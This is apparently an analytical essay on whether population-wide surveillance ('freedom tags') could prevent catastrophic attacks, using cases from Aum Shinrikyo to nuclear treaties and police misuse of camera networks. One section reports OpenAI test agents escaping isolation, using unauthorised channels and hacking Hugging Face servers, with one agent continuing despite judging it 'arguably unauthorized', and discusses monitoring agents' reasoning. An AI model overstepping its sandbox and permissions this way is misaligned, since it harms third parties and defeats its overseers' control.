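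On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by then. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at more than $1 billion. An organisation that large can hardly prepare an attack without leaving signs, and Aum had been trying to make weapons for five years.

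In 1989 Aum members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990, Bleek writes, the cult sprayed what it hoped was a lethal toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. The spraying apparently harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice it. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities, but it revived its biological work in 1992. In 1993, neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and a gelatinous substance raining down around it. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

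Freedom tags would have recorded nearly all of this. The software could have detected the cult's murders years before the subway attack, so it would not have needed to recognise an unfamiliar weapon. Bleek says roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while others helped, often without knowing what they were contributing to. The tags of those dozen members would have recorded the killings and probably the orders that led to them.

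The police learned a good deal without tags. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, killing seven or eight people (counts differ). The local police's main suspect was a resident. But by early August investigators also knew that someone affiliated with Aum had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that the casualties included a judge hearing a lawsuit involving the cult. These details come from *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau at the time. On 16 November, 124 days before the subway attack, the agency's laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum facility.

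Nine days after the laboratory's finding, Kakimi's bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's premises with 600 investigators. Senior officials discussed it for an hour on 15 December and decided a search was premature, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported the sarin traces on its front page, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). In late February the bureau decided to go ahead with about 3,000 investigators. It eventually set the search for 22 March, but the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin on 20 March.

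Two cases of unlawful confinement were supposed to justify the searches, but Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun that the police lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in them. The review of his book gives other reasons. A raid on a sarin plant could have killed officers, and the police needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. The Tokyo force, which had the elite investigators, had no jurisdiction until cult members abducted a man in the capital in February. The police also didn't realise how little time they had. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025).

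Tags would have removed some of these obstacles. Footage of the confined victims would have given the police their evidence, and recordings of Aum's planning might have corrected the belief that no attack was coming. But the police would still have needed protective clothing and somebody willing to order the raid. After the attack, they found legal grounds quickly. By early May they were holding more than 300 members, many on charges as minor as trespassing or failing to return a library book, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Such charges were presumably available in December too, but the police were not yet willing to use them.

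The delay may also have determined when the attack happened. A police officer told the book's reviewer that Aum struck because it had learned of the raid. Six of the cult's followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so a tip-off is possible. If the officer was right, hesitating after finding a dangerous group can give it time to find out and attack sooner. A government that monitored everyone would need raid teams, equipment and legal powers ready before the software found anything.

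### The anthrax letters

Aum's members had no lawful reason to make a nerve agent, but some scientists handle dangerous pathogens every day. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to New York and Washington, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department formally concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He had killed himself in July 2008, so no criminal court tested the case against him.

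Some of that case rested on genetics, which investigators used to trace the anthrax to a flask at Ivins's laboratory. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the reviewers confirmed genetic similarities that were consistent with the FBI's conclusion. But they also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the spores, that the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations for the similarities, and that the data did not rule out other sources. The reviewers took no position on anyone's guilt and did not see classified material.

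The FBI had other evidence. An agent wrote in an affidavit that Ivins was the custodian of the flask and could not adequately explain why he had worked late, alone in the laboratory, around the time of both mailings. Ivins said he sometimes went there to escape stress at home and spent time in the high-containment rooms to avoid a security guard who bothered him, according to PBS. Custody of the flask is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people had access to anthrax when security was spotty, as ProPublica reported.

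If the FBI was right, a tag would have filmed Ivins preparing the attack on those nights, but it is doubtful that anyone would have understood the footage. Working with anthrax was part of his job, so the software would have had to ignore it or alert officers every time he did it. Officers who had already dismissed a hundred such alerts would have had little reason to take the next one seriously. The clearest sign would have come when he took the material out of the laboratory or put it in an envelope. That might have left only minutes to stop him, although in this case the police could still have intercepted the letters in the post.

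Recordings would have been more useful after the first letters arrived. Investigators could have searched them for whoever had filled and posted the envelopes, and if doctors had recognised the illness quickly enough, the police might have caught the sender before the second mailing. The recordings could also have shown whether Ivins was guilty or innocent, which the laboratory evidence left open. But with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, identifying the culprit after the first release might be too late to prevent a pandemic.

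Other warnings about Ivins required no cameras. A court-authorised panel later found that he had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist about a year before the laboratory hired him. He gave her name on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, CBS News reports. The panel concluded that his history of mental illness should have kept him away from dangerous pathogens. It also found that only his commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting, according to Lawfare. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, an Army spokeswoman told CBS News.

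Better vetting would therefore have given good reason to keep Ivins out of the laboratory, whether or not he sent the letters, but it would not have shown that he was going to send them. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. A two-person rule would have put a colleague in the room on those late nights, and a fellow microbiologist is more likely than a freedom officer to recognise work with no legitimate purpose.

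### What AI gives an attacker

Aum never made an effective biological weapon, although it had millions of dollars and a few members with relevant training. Bleek thinks its experience shows the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working in a laboratory and cannot easily get from a book. He also blames the cult's bungling, which a later group might avoid.

If AI could supply the missing skill, an attack might need fewer people and less time, which would make attacks more likely and harder to detect. The software would have 1,825 person-days of activity to analyse from Bostrom's five-person group, but only 30 if one person with a good AI assistant could do the work in a month. At the same one in 1,000 chance of detection per person-day, the overall probability of detection would fall from 84 per cent to 3 per cent.

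In the best public test of whether AI gives beginners this skill, novices with help from language models did not do significantly better than those without it on the primary measure of success. The test was a randomised trial of tasks in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received which treatment, so they could not choose a measure to suit the results. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had tested only short tasks.

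A null result is weaker evidence when few people succeed. If five of 100 unaided novices and ten of 100 aided ones finished a difficult task, AI might have doubled the success rate, but the difference would be too small to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models it used did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is much weaker evidence about the models available now.

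Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. But the company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

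In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of the public evidence, posted on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR pointed out that the company depends on human-intensive evaluations. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 introduced after May. Tests that need a lot of human work are hard to repeat for every new model, so the evidence may keep lagging behind the technology.

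The company's assessments are consistent with the trial, which tested older models on beginners. They suggest that AI could increase the danger from both well-resourced groups and individuals with basic training. Monitoring would work much better against the groups, which still have to recruit people, buy equipment and hold meetings, all of which tags would record. A single person working with an AI assistant would leave far less for the software to detect.

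That person's conversations with the assistant might be the best evidence available, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. Text also takes far less computing power to search than video. If the attacker used an open-weight model at home, no AI company would see the conversations, but a tag could still film the screen.

### Attacks carried out by software

Somebody who uses AI to attack computers also leaves evidence on a screen, but security professionals look for the same flaws with the same tools. The difference is usually whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, which a camera cannot show. Officers could check for a contract, as a DNA supplier checks a customer, but the attack might be over before they finished.

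AI also reduces the work a human attacker has to do. An attacker might need to type only a short instruction, after which software could search for weaknesses for days while the tag filmed its wearer doing unrelated things. Defenders would learn more by monitoring the computers under attack.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had ordered the attack. AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and using other software. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but they got out and communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that such agents can "take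 dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test and had no plan to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's timeline, they found usable passwords and keys on 10 July, were running commands on Hugging Face's machines the next day, and had spread through several groups of servers by 12 July.

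If everyone at OpenAI had worn a freedom tag, the footage would have shown engineers starting a test and doing their jobs. No one had a guilty intention to detect, and the people responsible did not know what the agents were doing. The attack killed nobody and fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But agents that acted the same way against a hospital network or a power grid could do much more harm, and population monitoring would reveal just as little. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

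OpenAI's monitoring of its own computers picked up warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that led responders to the message board, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the security team cleaned up the affected system, still without understanding what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI restarted its tests. An investigation connected the agents with Hugging Face only after another alert on 19 July, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

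The people who saw the early signs, like the Japanese police in 1994, had accurate information, but those with the power to intervene did not grasp what it meant. Better sensors would not have been enough in either case.

Software agents are in one respect easier to monitor than people, because many of them write out their reasoning before acting and OpenAI can read it. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before reasoning that it should continue for the sake of the goal. A tag could not record such a thought in a human attacker who kept it to himself. OpenAI now plans to spend much more computing power on checking this reasoning while agents work. This will catch dangerous behaviour only if the written reasoning reflects what an agent goes on to do, and only where somebody checks it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to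 reach comparable abilities soon.

### Sudden attacks and accidents

Monitoring can stop someone from building a very simple weapon only if the work takes longer than detection and the police response combined. In Bostrom's most extreme version of "easy nukes", anybody could build a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. If the software recognised the work within the first hour, police in a city could arrive before the bomb was finished. If the work took ten minutes, they would arrive after the explosion even if the software recognised the first step instantly.

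The first attack would also make others more likely. Bostrom expects that once somebody had used such a weapon, the idea would become familiar everywhere, so many people might soon try it. Response teams able to handle one alert at a time would then face dozens, when roads and communications were at their worst.

Cameras could also help with laboratory accidents, which have no attacker. The Army laboratory where Ivins worked had anthrax contamination in three places in one suite, and bacteria had spread from secure areas into unprotected ones, according to an Army report that The Washington Times (2008) obtained. Software could compare footage of staff with the written procedure and flag a missed step at once, which is far easier than inferring an intention. The laboratory could do this itself, without involving the police or filming anyone outside the building. It would probably work best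 if managers did not punish staff for what the cameras recorded, because fear of punishment gives staff a reason to conceal mistakes.

Some accidents happen even when everybody follows the procedure. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the case to introduce the Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk that devastates civilisation by accident. Someone monitoring the preparations would have seen experts carefully carrying out an approved plan, so independent scientists checking the calculations would have had a better chance of finding the mistake.

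### How much of the list monitoring covers

Population monitoring works well against one of the six threats, an outside group that spends months or years preparing a biological or chemical attack. It helps somewhat against authorised scientists and people who use AI to attack computers, but very little against agents acting on their own, sudden attacks and accidents.

The six threats are not equally likely, so stopping one of them would not necessarily remove a sixth of the danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that monitoring prevented 80 per cent of catastrophes caused by outside groups, 30 per cent of those caused by authorised scientists or AI-assisted hackers, and none of the rest. If all six threats were equally likely, monitoring would prevent 23 per cent of catastrophes. If outside groups accounted for half of catastrophes and the other five threats for a tenth each, it would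 prevent 46 per cent. If AI agents accounted for half instead, it would prevent 14 per cent.

The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest if the main danger comes from organised groups. Repeating the novice trial with current models, and with enough participants to detect a modest benefit, would help test whether it does. If AI let one beginner do the work of a team, the danger from individuals would grow and monitoring would catch a smaller share of attackers. Monitoring would keep more of its value if AI mainly helped groups that were already capable.

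Monitoring could cover more of the threats on the list if governments watched different things. For example, they could require AI developers to log what their agents do and to stop a test when the logs show an escape. This would address a threat that tags cannot detect, and it would mean watching a limited number of companies and data centres instead of eight billion people.

The assumed 80 per cent for outside groups also depends on the police acting more promptly than Japan's did against Aum.

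## Foreign territory and government weapons programmes

A national surveillance system can stop only the attackers who live under it, and would-be attackers live all over the world. Even if a government caught every plotter at home, a virus made abroad could arrive by plane, and someone with a laptop could attack the power grid from another continent. A national system also does nothing about governments that make such weapons themselves.

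### The people left out

At Bostrom's rate of one attacker per million people, a system covering 95 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave 400 million unwatched, including about 400 attackers. Even if the system caught every attacker it covered, two-thirds of the original risk would remain, on the earlier assumptions about how many attackers it takes to devastate civilisation.

One country's refusal could open a gap almost this large. The United States has a little over 4 per cent of the world's population, so if it alone refused, about 340 attackers would be outside the system. Even a country of one million people would contain one attacker on average, and if attackers are scattered at random, it would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

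Attackers can also move to countries the system doesn't cover. If one in ten of the 7,600 inside the system emigrated before starting work, the number outside would rise from 400 to 1,160, and the remaining risk would rise to 79 per cent. Officials could flag people who leave for unmonitored countries, but huge numbers of people travel for ordinary reasons, and someone who hasn't begun to prepare has done nothing the software could detect. The unmonitored territory would probably also include places that their governments barely control, where a plotter would have little to fear from local police.

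### The delinquent state

Bostrom accepts that a gap like this would be intolerable. If one malicious use of a biological weapon could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argues, every state would need continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or something equally reliable. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even one with otherwise admirable institutions, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

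His scheme therefore needs strong global governance as well as preventive policing, so that states cooperate even if they have strong incentives to break an agreement or refuse to sign one.

Bostrom's hypothesis allows for one superpower becoming dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, without a treaty or even fully legitimate means. But other nuclear-armed states might regard a foreign power filming their ministers and soldiers as little different from conquest, so an attempt to impose the system could start the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

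International agreement would be safer but slow. Bostrom expects holdouts and domestic opposition to delay some treaties for decades, whereas a dangerous invention might leave only days to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet managed only limited disarmament.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

Nuclear safeguards are the closest existing model for making states prove what is happening on their territory. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. This is possible because few facilities can produce the material for a bomb.

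Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. But inspectors are better at detecting violations than other states are at stopping them. In the early 1990s the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the agency's own measurements. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The IAEA, which now has to monitor the country from outside, has continued to see signs that it is producing material for weapons, according to a US report summarised by the Arms Control Association. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

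States can try to enforce the rules by military force, but inspectors may lose access as a result. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the agency. *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Arms Control Association, 2026) noted beforehand that the NPT members' 2026 meeting to review the treaty would follow a US-Israeli war against Iran. The conference failed, and its president called this "not surprising", according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026).

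The United States and Russia, which have the most nuclear weapons, no longer inspect each other either. The New START treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed short-notice inspections. The inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That week a US official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the explosion to avoid detection. The head of the organisation that runs the worldwide monitoring network said it had identified no event matching a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. If governments cannot agree on whether a nuclear explosion took place, they will find it harder to agree on whether another country's software is properly monitoring its citizens.

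The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It now has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members are instead supposed to send one another annual declarations. The US State Department (2025) counted a little over 110 declarations for 2024, when the treaty had 186 members, so about four in ten members sent none.

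Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and halted in 2001. In 2022 members put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group. The group could not complete its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the meetings. By August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). But every member has to accept the whole text, and Russia and Iran have raised objections. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

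Even if delegates agree, the draft would not create inspections; it proposes another working group to discuss verification. In August, delegates were still negotiating what the group could discuss and whether any resulting arrangements might be legally binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

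A weapons ban can be useful even without inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and he largely credits the treaty that bans them. But the defence Bostrom describes has a much stricter requirement, because every state must comply and keep complying.

Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and there is no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to measure. Population monitoring would be even harder to inspect, because foreign inspectors would have to check that a government was watching everyone and acting on what it saw. They could stage mock attacks, but repeating the earlier test of 300 mock attacks in each of the 193 United Nations member states would take about 58,000 attacks, and every government would have to let foreigners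 rehearse attacks on its territory.

Existing inspection bodies are already short of support. In October 2026, Stricker described US restrictions on funding for two leading agencies in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, and Koblentz wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

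### How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

Monitoring citizens does not restrain the government that runs the system. Its weapons scientists would be following orders, and the officers reviewing their footage would also work for the government.

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, most of it after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for developing vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did some of this work, but its institutes also developed anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Biopreparat and the defence ministry's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

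In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States concluded that the outbreak came from a weapons facility, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, but American investigators could not visit the site. The United States had more success with an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, which satellites could photograph. It told Moscow that further strategic arms agreements would be impossible unless the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to dismantle it.

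Insiders exposed Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had realised. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts denied making weapons and restricted access. The following year Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior officials, moved to the United States and supplied further details. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed, 17 years after the Soviet Union became a party to the treaty.

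If every Soviet citizen had worn a freedom tag, the footage would have shown the entire programme to the security services, which were already helping to keep it secret. The tags would also have made Pasechnik's defection harder. Suppose 5,000 people know enough to expose a programme, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody talks for 15 years is about 2 per cent. If surveillance makes each person a tenth as likely to talk, that chance rises to 69 per cent. Domestic monitoring could therefore help a government hide the kind of weapon that Bostrom wants monitoring to stop.

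Footage could help expose a government's weapons programme if foreigners had access to it. International inspectors with cameras in Biopreparat's institutes would probably have noticed the weapons work, and they would not have needed to film the rest of the population. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. But a government that will not let inspectors into a laboratory is unlikely to let its rivals watch video from inside it.

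### Programmes that may exist now

The State Department says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. In its April 2025 report on arms-control compliance, the department makes accusations of varying strength against four countries.

| Country | State Department's finding | Declarations under the BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Sent regularly, reporting "nothing new to declare" on biodefence research |
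| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | One, in 1990, which reported nothing |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Did research with possible weapons uses, and may not have eliminated a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s | Every year since 1989, without ever disclosing that programme |

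These are one government's assessments, and much of the evidence is not public. In 2003, American officials wrongly told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The findings on Iran and China are more tentative than the other two. The department says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered civilian research to be kept available for weapons use, and does not have enough information to tell whether China destroyed its old programme.

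According to the Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote*, European governments confirmed in February 2026 that epibatidine, a nerve toxin derived from a poison dart frog, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. This would show that a state was willing to use a toxin against one person, but not that it could kill millions.

Russia has in turn claimed since 2022 that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry in November 2022, and that the UN had said in March that it had no data showing a violation. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, published material describing about 40 US laboratories in Ukraine that had researched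 pathogens, though such research can be entirely peaceful. Without inspectors, neither Washington nor Moscow can settle its accusations in a way the other would have to accept.

A state programme is dangerous even if its leaders never intend to start a pandemic. Unlike the apocalyptic residual, governments can usually be deterred by the threat of retaliation. But their programmes train specialists and keep dangerous material that an employee could steal or release by accident. At Bostrom's rate, an organisation with 50,000 staff has about a one in 20 chance of employing an attacker, who might already have access to a finished weapon.

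### Control at home and war abroad

Bostrom distinguishes the danger posed by individuals from what he calls a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a technology gives powerful states strong incentives to use it destructively. In his example, "safe first strike", a country that attacks first can destroy its rival's weapons and avoid retaliation. Each side then has reason to attack first, although both would prefer that neither attacked.

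He concedes that domestic surveillance might make this danger worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Better control of the population might help states verify treaties, but he thinks it equally plausible that, without reliable ways to resolve international disputes, it would on balance create or aggravate such conflicts. A government that could find every draft evader and stop every protest would also have less reason to fear opposition at home to a war.

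Bostrom's remedy is to build global governance alongside surveillance, but he observes that states' ability to monitor their citizens is growing much faster than effective global governance. If that continues, the world may spend a long time with powerful domestic surveillance and no dependable way to prevent wars. Someone who fears governments more than lone attackers could therefore accept Bostrom's framework and still oppose building the surveillance first.

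### Acting from another country

An attacker can rent a server in one country, order equipment from a second and use an AI model run by a company in a third. These foreign services offer limited protection to an attacker who lives in a monitored country, because the tag still films the screen. But if the attacker lives in an unmonitored country, tags on everyone in the target country reveal nothing about the preparations, and only companies and intelligence agencies that deal with the attacker from a distance might notice something.

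Countries that share what they notice can connect parts of a plot that no single country sees in full. The email that led the FBI to Najibullah Zazi in Denver was addressed to a courier in Pakistan. French police could read EncroChat's messages because the servers were in France, and police in other countries used those messages to make arrests. Similarly, a supplier that refuses a suspicious order from abroad could warn the customer's local police and other suppliers.

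Sharing cannot supply information that nobody collected. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model from a foreign website, for instance, the developer has no record of how it is used. Formal requests for evidence between countries often take months. Agencies can pass on an urgent warning within minutes, but the foreign police still have to believe it and act. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an American company had information that Canadian police might have used, but did not call them because the case did not meet its own threshold for referral. Before the 11 September attacks, the CIA failed to pass important information even to the FBI, an agency of the same government.

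Sharing everything would not help either. In the earlier example, a partner that received every alert would get about 1,000 innocent names for each attacker, and might soon stop reading the alerts. If a government suspects a rival of having a secret weapons programme, it might also hesitate to explain how its software detects weapons work, because the rival could use the explanation to hide the programme better.

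### What a partial coalition would achieve

Suppose people around the world would otherwise start an average of one catastrophic pandemic a year, and a coalition of states catches every attacker on its territory. The table shows the average wait for a pandemic, first if no attackers move, then if one in ten of the coalition's attackers leaves before starting work on an attack.

| Share of the world's people monitored | Average wait if nobody moves | Average wait if one in ten moves |
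|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 80% | 5 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | 20 years | 6.9 years |
| 99% | 100 years | 9.2 years |

A large coalition looks very useful if attackers stay put, as in the first column of results, because twenty years might be long enough to develop vaccines, install air filters and persuade more states to join. Even modest migration removes most of that benefit. Expanding the coalition from 95 to 99 per cent of the world adds 80 years with no migration, but just over two if a tenth of attackers leave. With that much migration, members would gain more by stopping attackers from moving than by recruiting another country, though this would mean restricting everyone else's travel too.

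A coalition would protect its own members better against weapons with local effects, such as bombs. It would stop residents from attacking their own cities, and it could require visitors to wear tags, although missiles and smuggled weapons could still get through. Most of the benefit would go to members, which would give other states a reason to join. A pathogen that spreads worldwide gives states a reason to stay out, because a country that refused to monitor its people would still benefit when its neighbours prevented a pandemic.

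Members could also make the gap less dangerous through access controls. If they produced most of the world's specialised laboratory equipment, they could sell it only to customers they had checked, without filming anyone abroad. BWC members have argued about such restrictions for decades. Some importing countries want the right to challenge a refusal to sell, while exporters insist on making the decision themselves. CBW Events considers this probably the hardest issue in the current negotiations. A coalition that withheld equipment until a country agreed to monitor its whole population would be asking for much more than any exporter does now.

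## Misuse by insiders, intruders and later governments

A system that could watch everyone would also be useful for stalking, crime and repression. An employee could look up a former partner, an outsider could break in, or a later government could change what counts as a threat. All three have happened with systems that record less than a freedom tag would, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

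### Employees who look up people they know

Between January 2003 and September 2013 the US National Security Agency confirmed 12 cases in which people had intentionally misused its power to intercept communications, according to a letter to Congress from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013). Eight involved a spouse, a lover or a former partner. One employee suspected her husband of being unfaithful and ended up collecting his phone calls. Another targeted nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women over about five years and listened to their conversations.

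Audits of search records uncovered four of the 12 cases. In one, a man looked up six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and auditors noticed within four days. Another four cases came to light because the employee confessed, once after seven years. Seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before facing formal discipline. Twelve cases in more than ten years is a small number, but it includes only known cases, and the confessions suggest that the auditors were missing some.

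Many more cases involve local police. Flock, an American company, has more than 120,000 cameras that photograph passing cars, and police officers can look up a number plate without a warrant to see where the car has been. By August 2026, at least 50 officers had faced charges or official accusations of using number-plate readers for unauthorised purposes, 46 of them with Flock's system, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were spying on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet.

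One of the accused was the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia. Search records show that he looked up the number plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The former girlfriend learned of the system only because he mentioned it in a text message. She did not feel safe complaining to the department he led, and a judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators later arrested him, and he died before any trial.

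David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Forty-six officers would be about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. If freedom officers misbehaved at the same rate, the 770,000 needed to review one alert per person a year would include about 250 known abusers. The true number would probably be higher. Most of the stalking cases came to light because a victim complained, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. A victim would have no reason to complain if the officer kept quiet about what he had seen. A tag would also show him the inside of her home as well as her car.

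### Auditing the searches

Software can check every search, which human supervisors rarely do. In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle. Flock (2026) says the tool has led to dismissals and arrests, but gives no figure for how much misuse the tool misses.

In Shively, Kentucky, the auditing tool flagged a police officer on a Monday, and he was in custody the next day. Morales, in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, reports for CNN that investigators counted 2,048 searches he had made between January and May for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. He made 241 of them while a court order protected her from him. The tool apparently flagged him about three months after his last search. Automatic auditing can therefore work very quickly once someone switches it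 on, but here it came too late to prevent the harassment.

Flock had left the tool optional, and about a third of its customers used it. In August the company announced that every agency would have to use it by the end of the year, according to Scripps News' *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. Officers with unusual search patterns will lose access until an administrator reviews their activity, and searches will need a case number except in emergencies.

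A case number helps only if someone checks the search against the case. The Kentucky officer had justified his searches by citing a drugs investigation that had nothing to do with her. In Indianapolis, prosecutors accuse an officer of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, which would have put the wrong name in the records. Reviewers may also misuse the system. In Milwaukee, a detective who had investigated another officer's misuse of Flock now faces charges himself.

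Outsiders have sometimes been better than police departments at detecting misuse. Reporters in Florida found two alleged stalkers by studying search records that the police had released, and the Institute for Justice says other victims learned of the searches from a website that collects such records. But publishing searches in full would warn criminals that the police were looking for them. An independent auditor, whom the police could not choose or dismiss, could check the full records without alerting criminals.

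### Outsiders who get in

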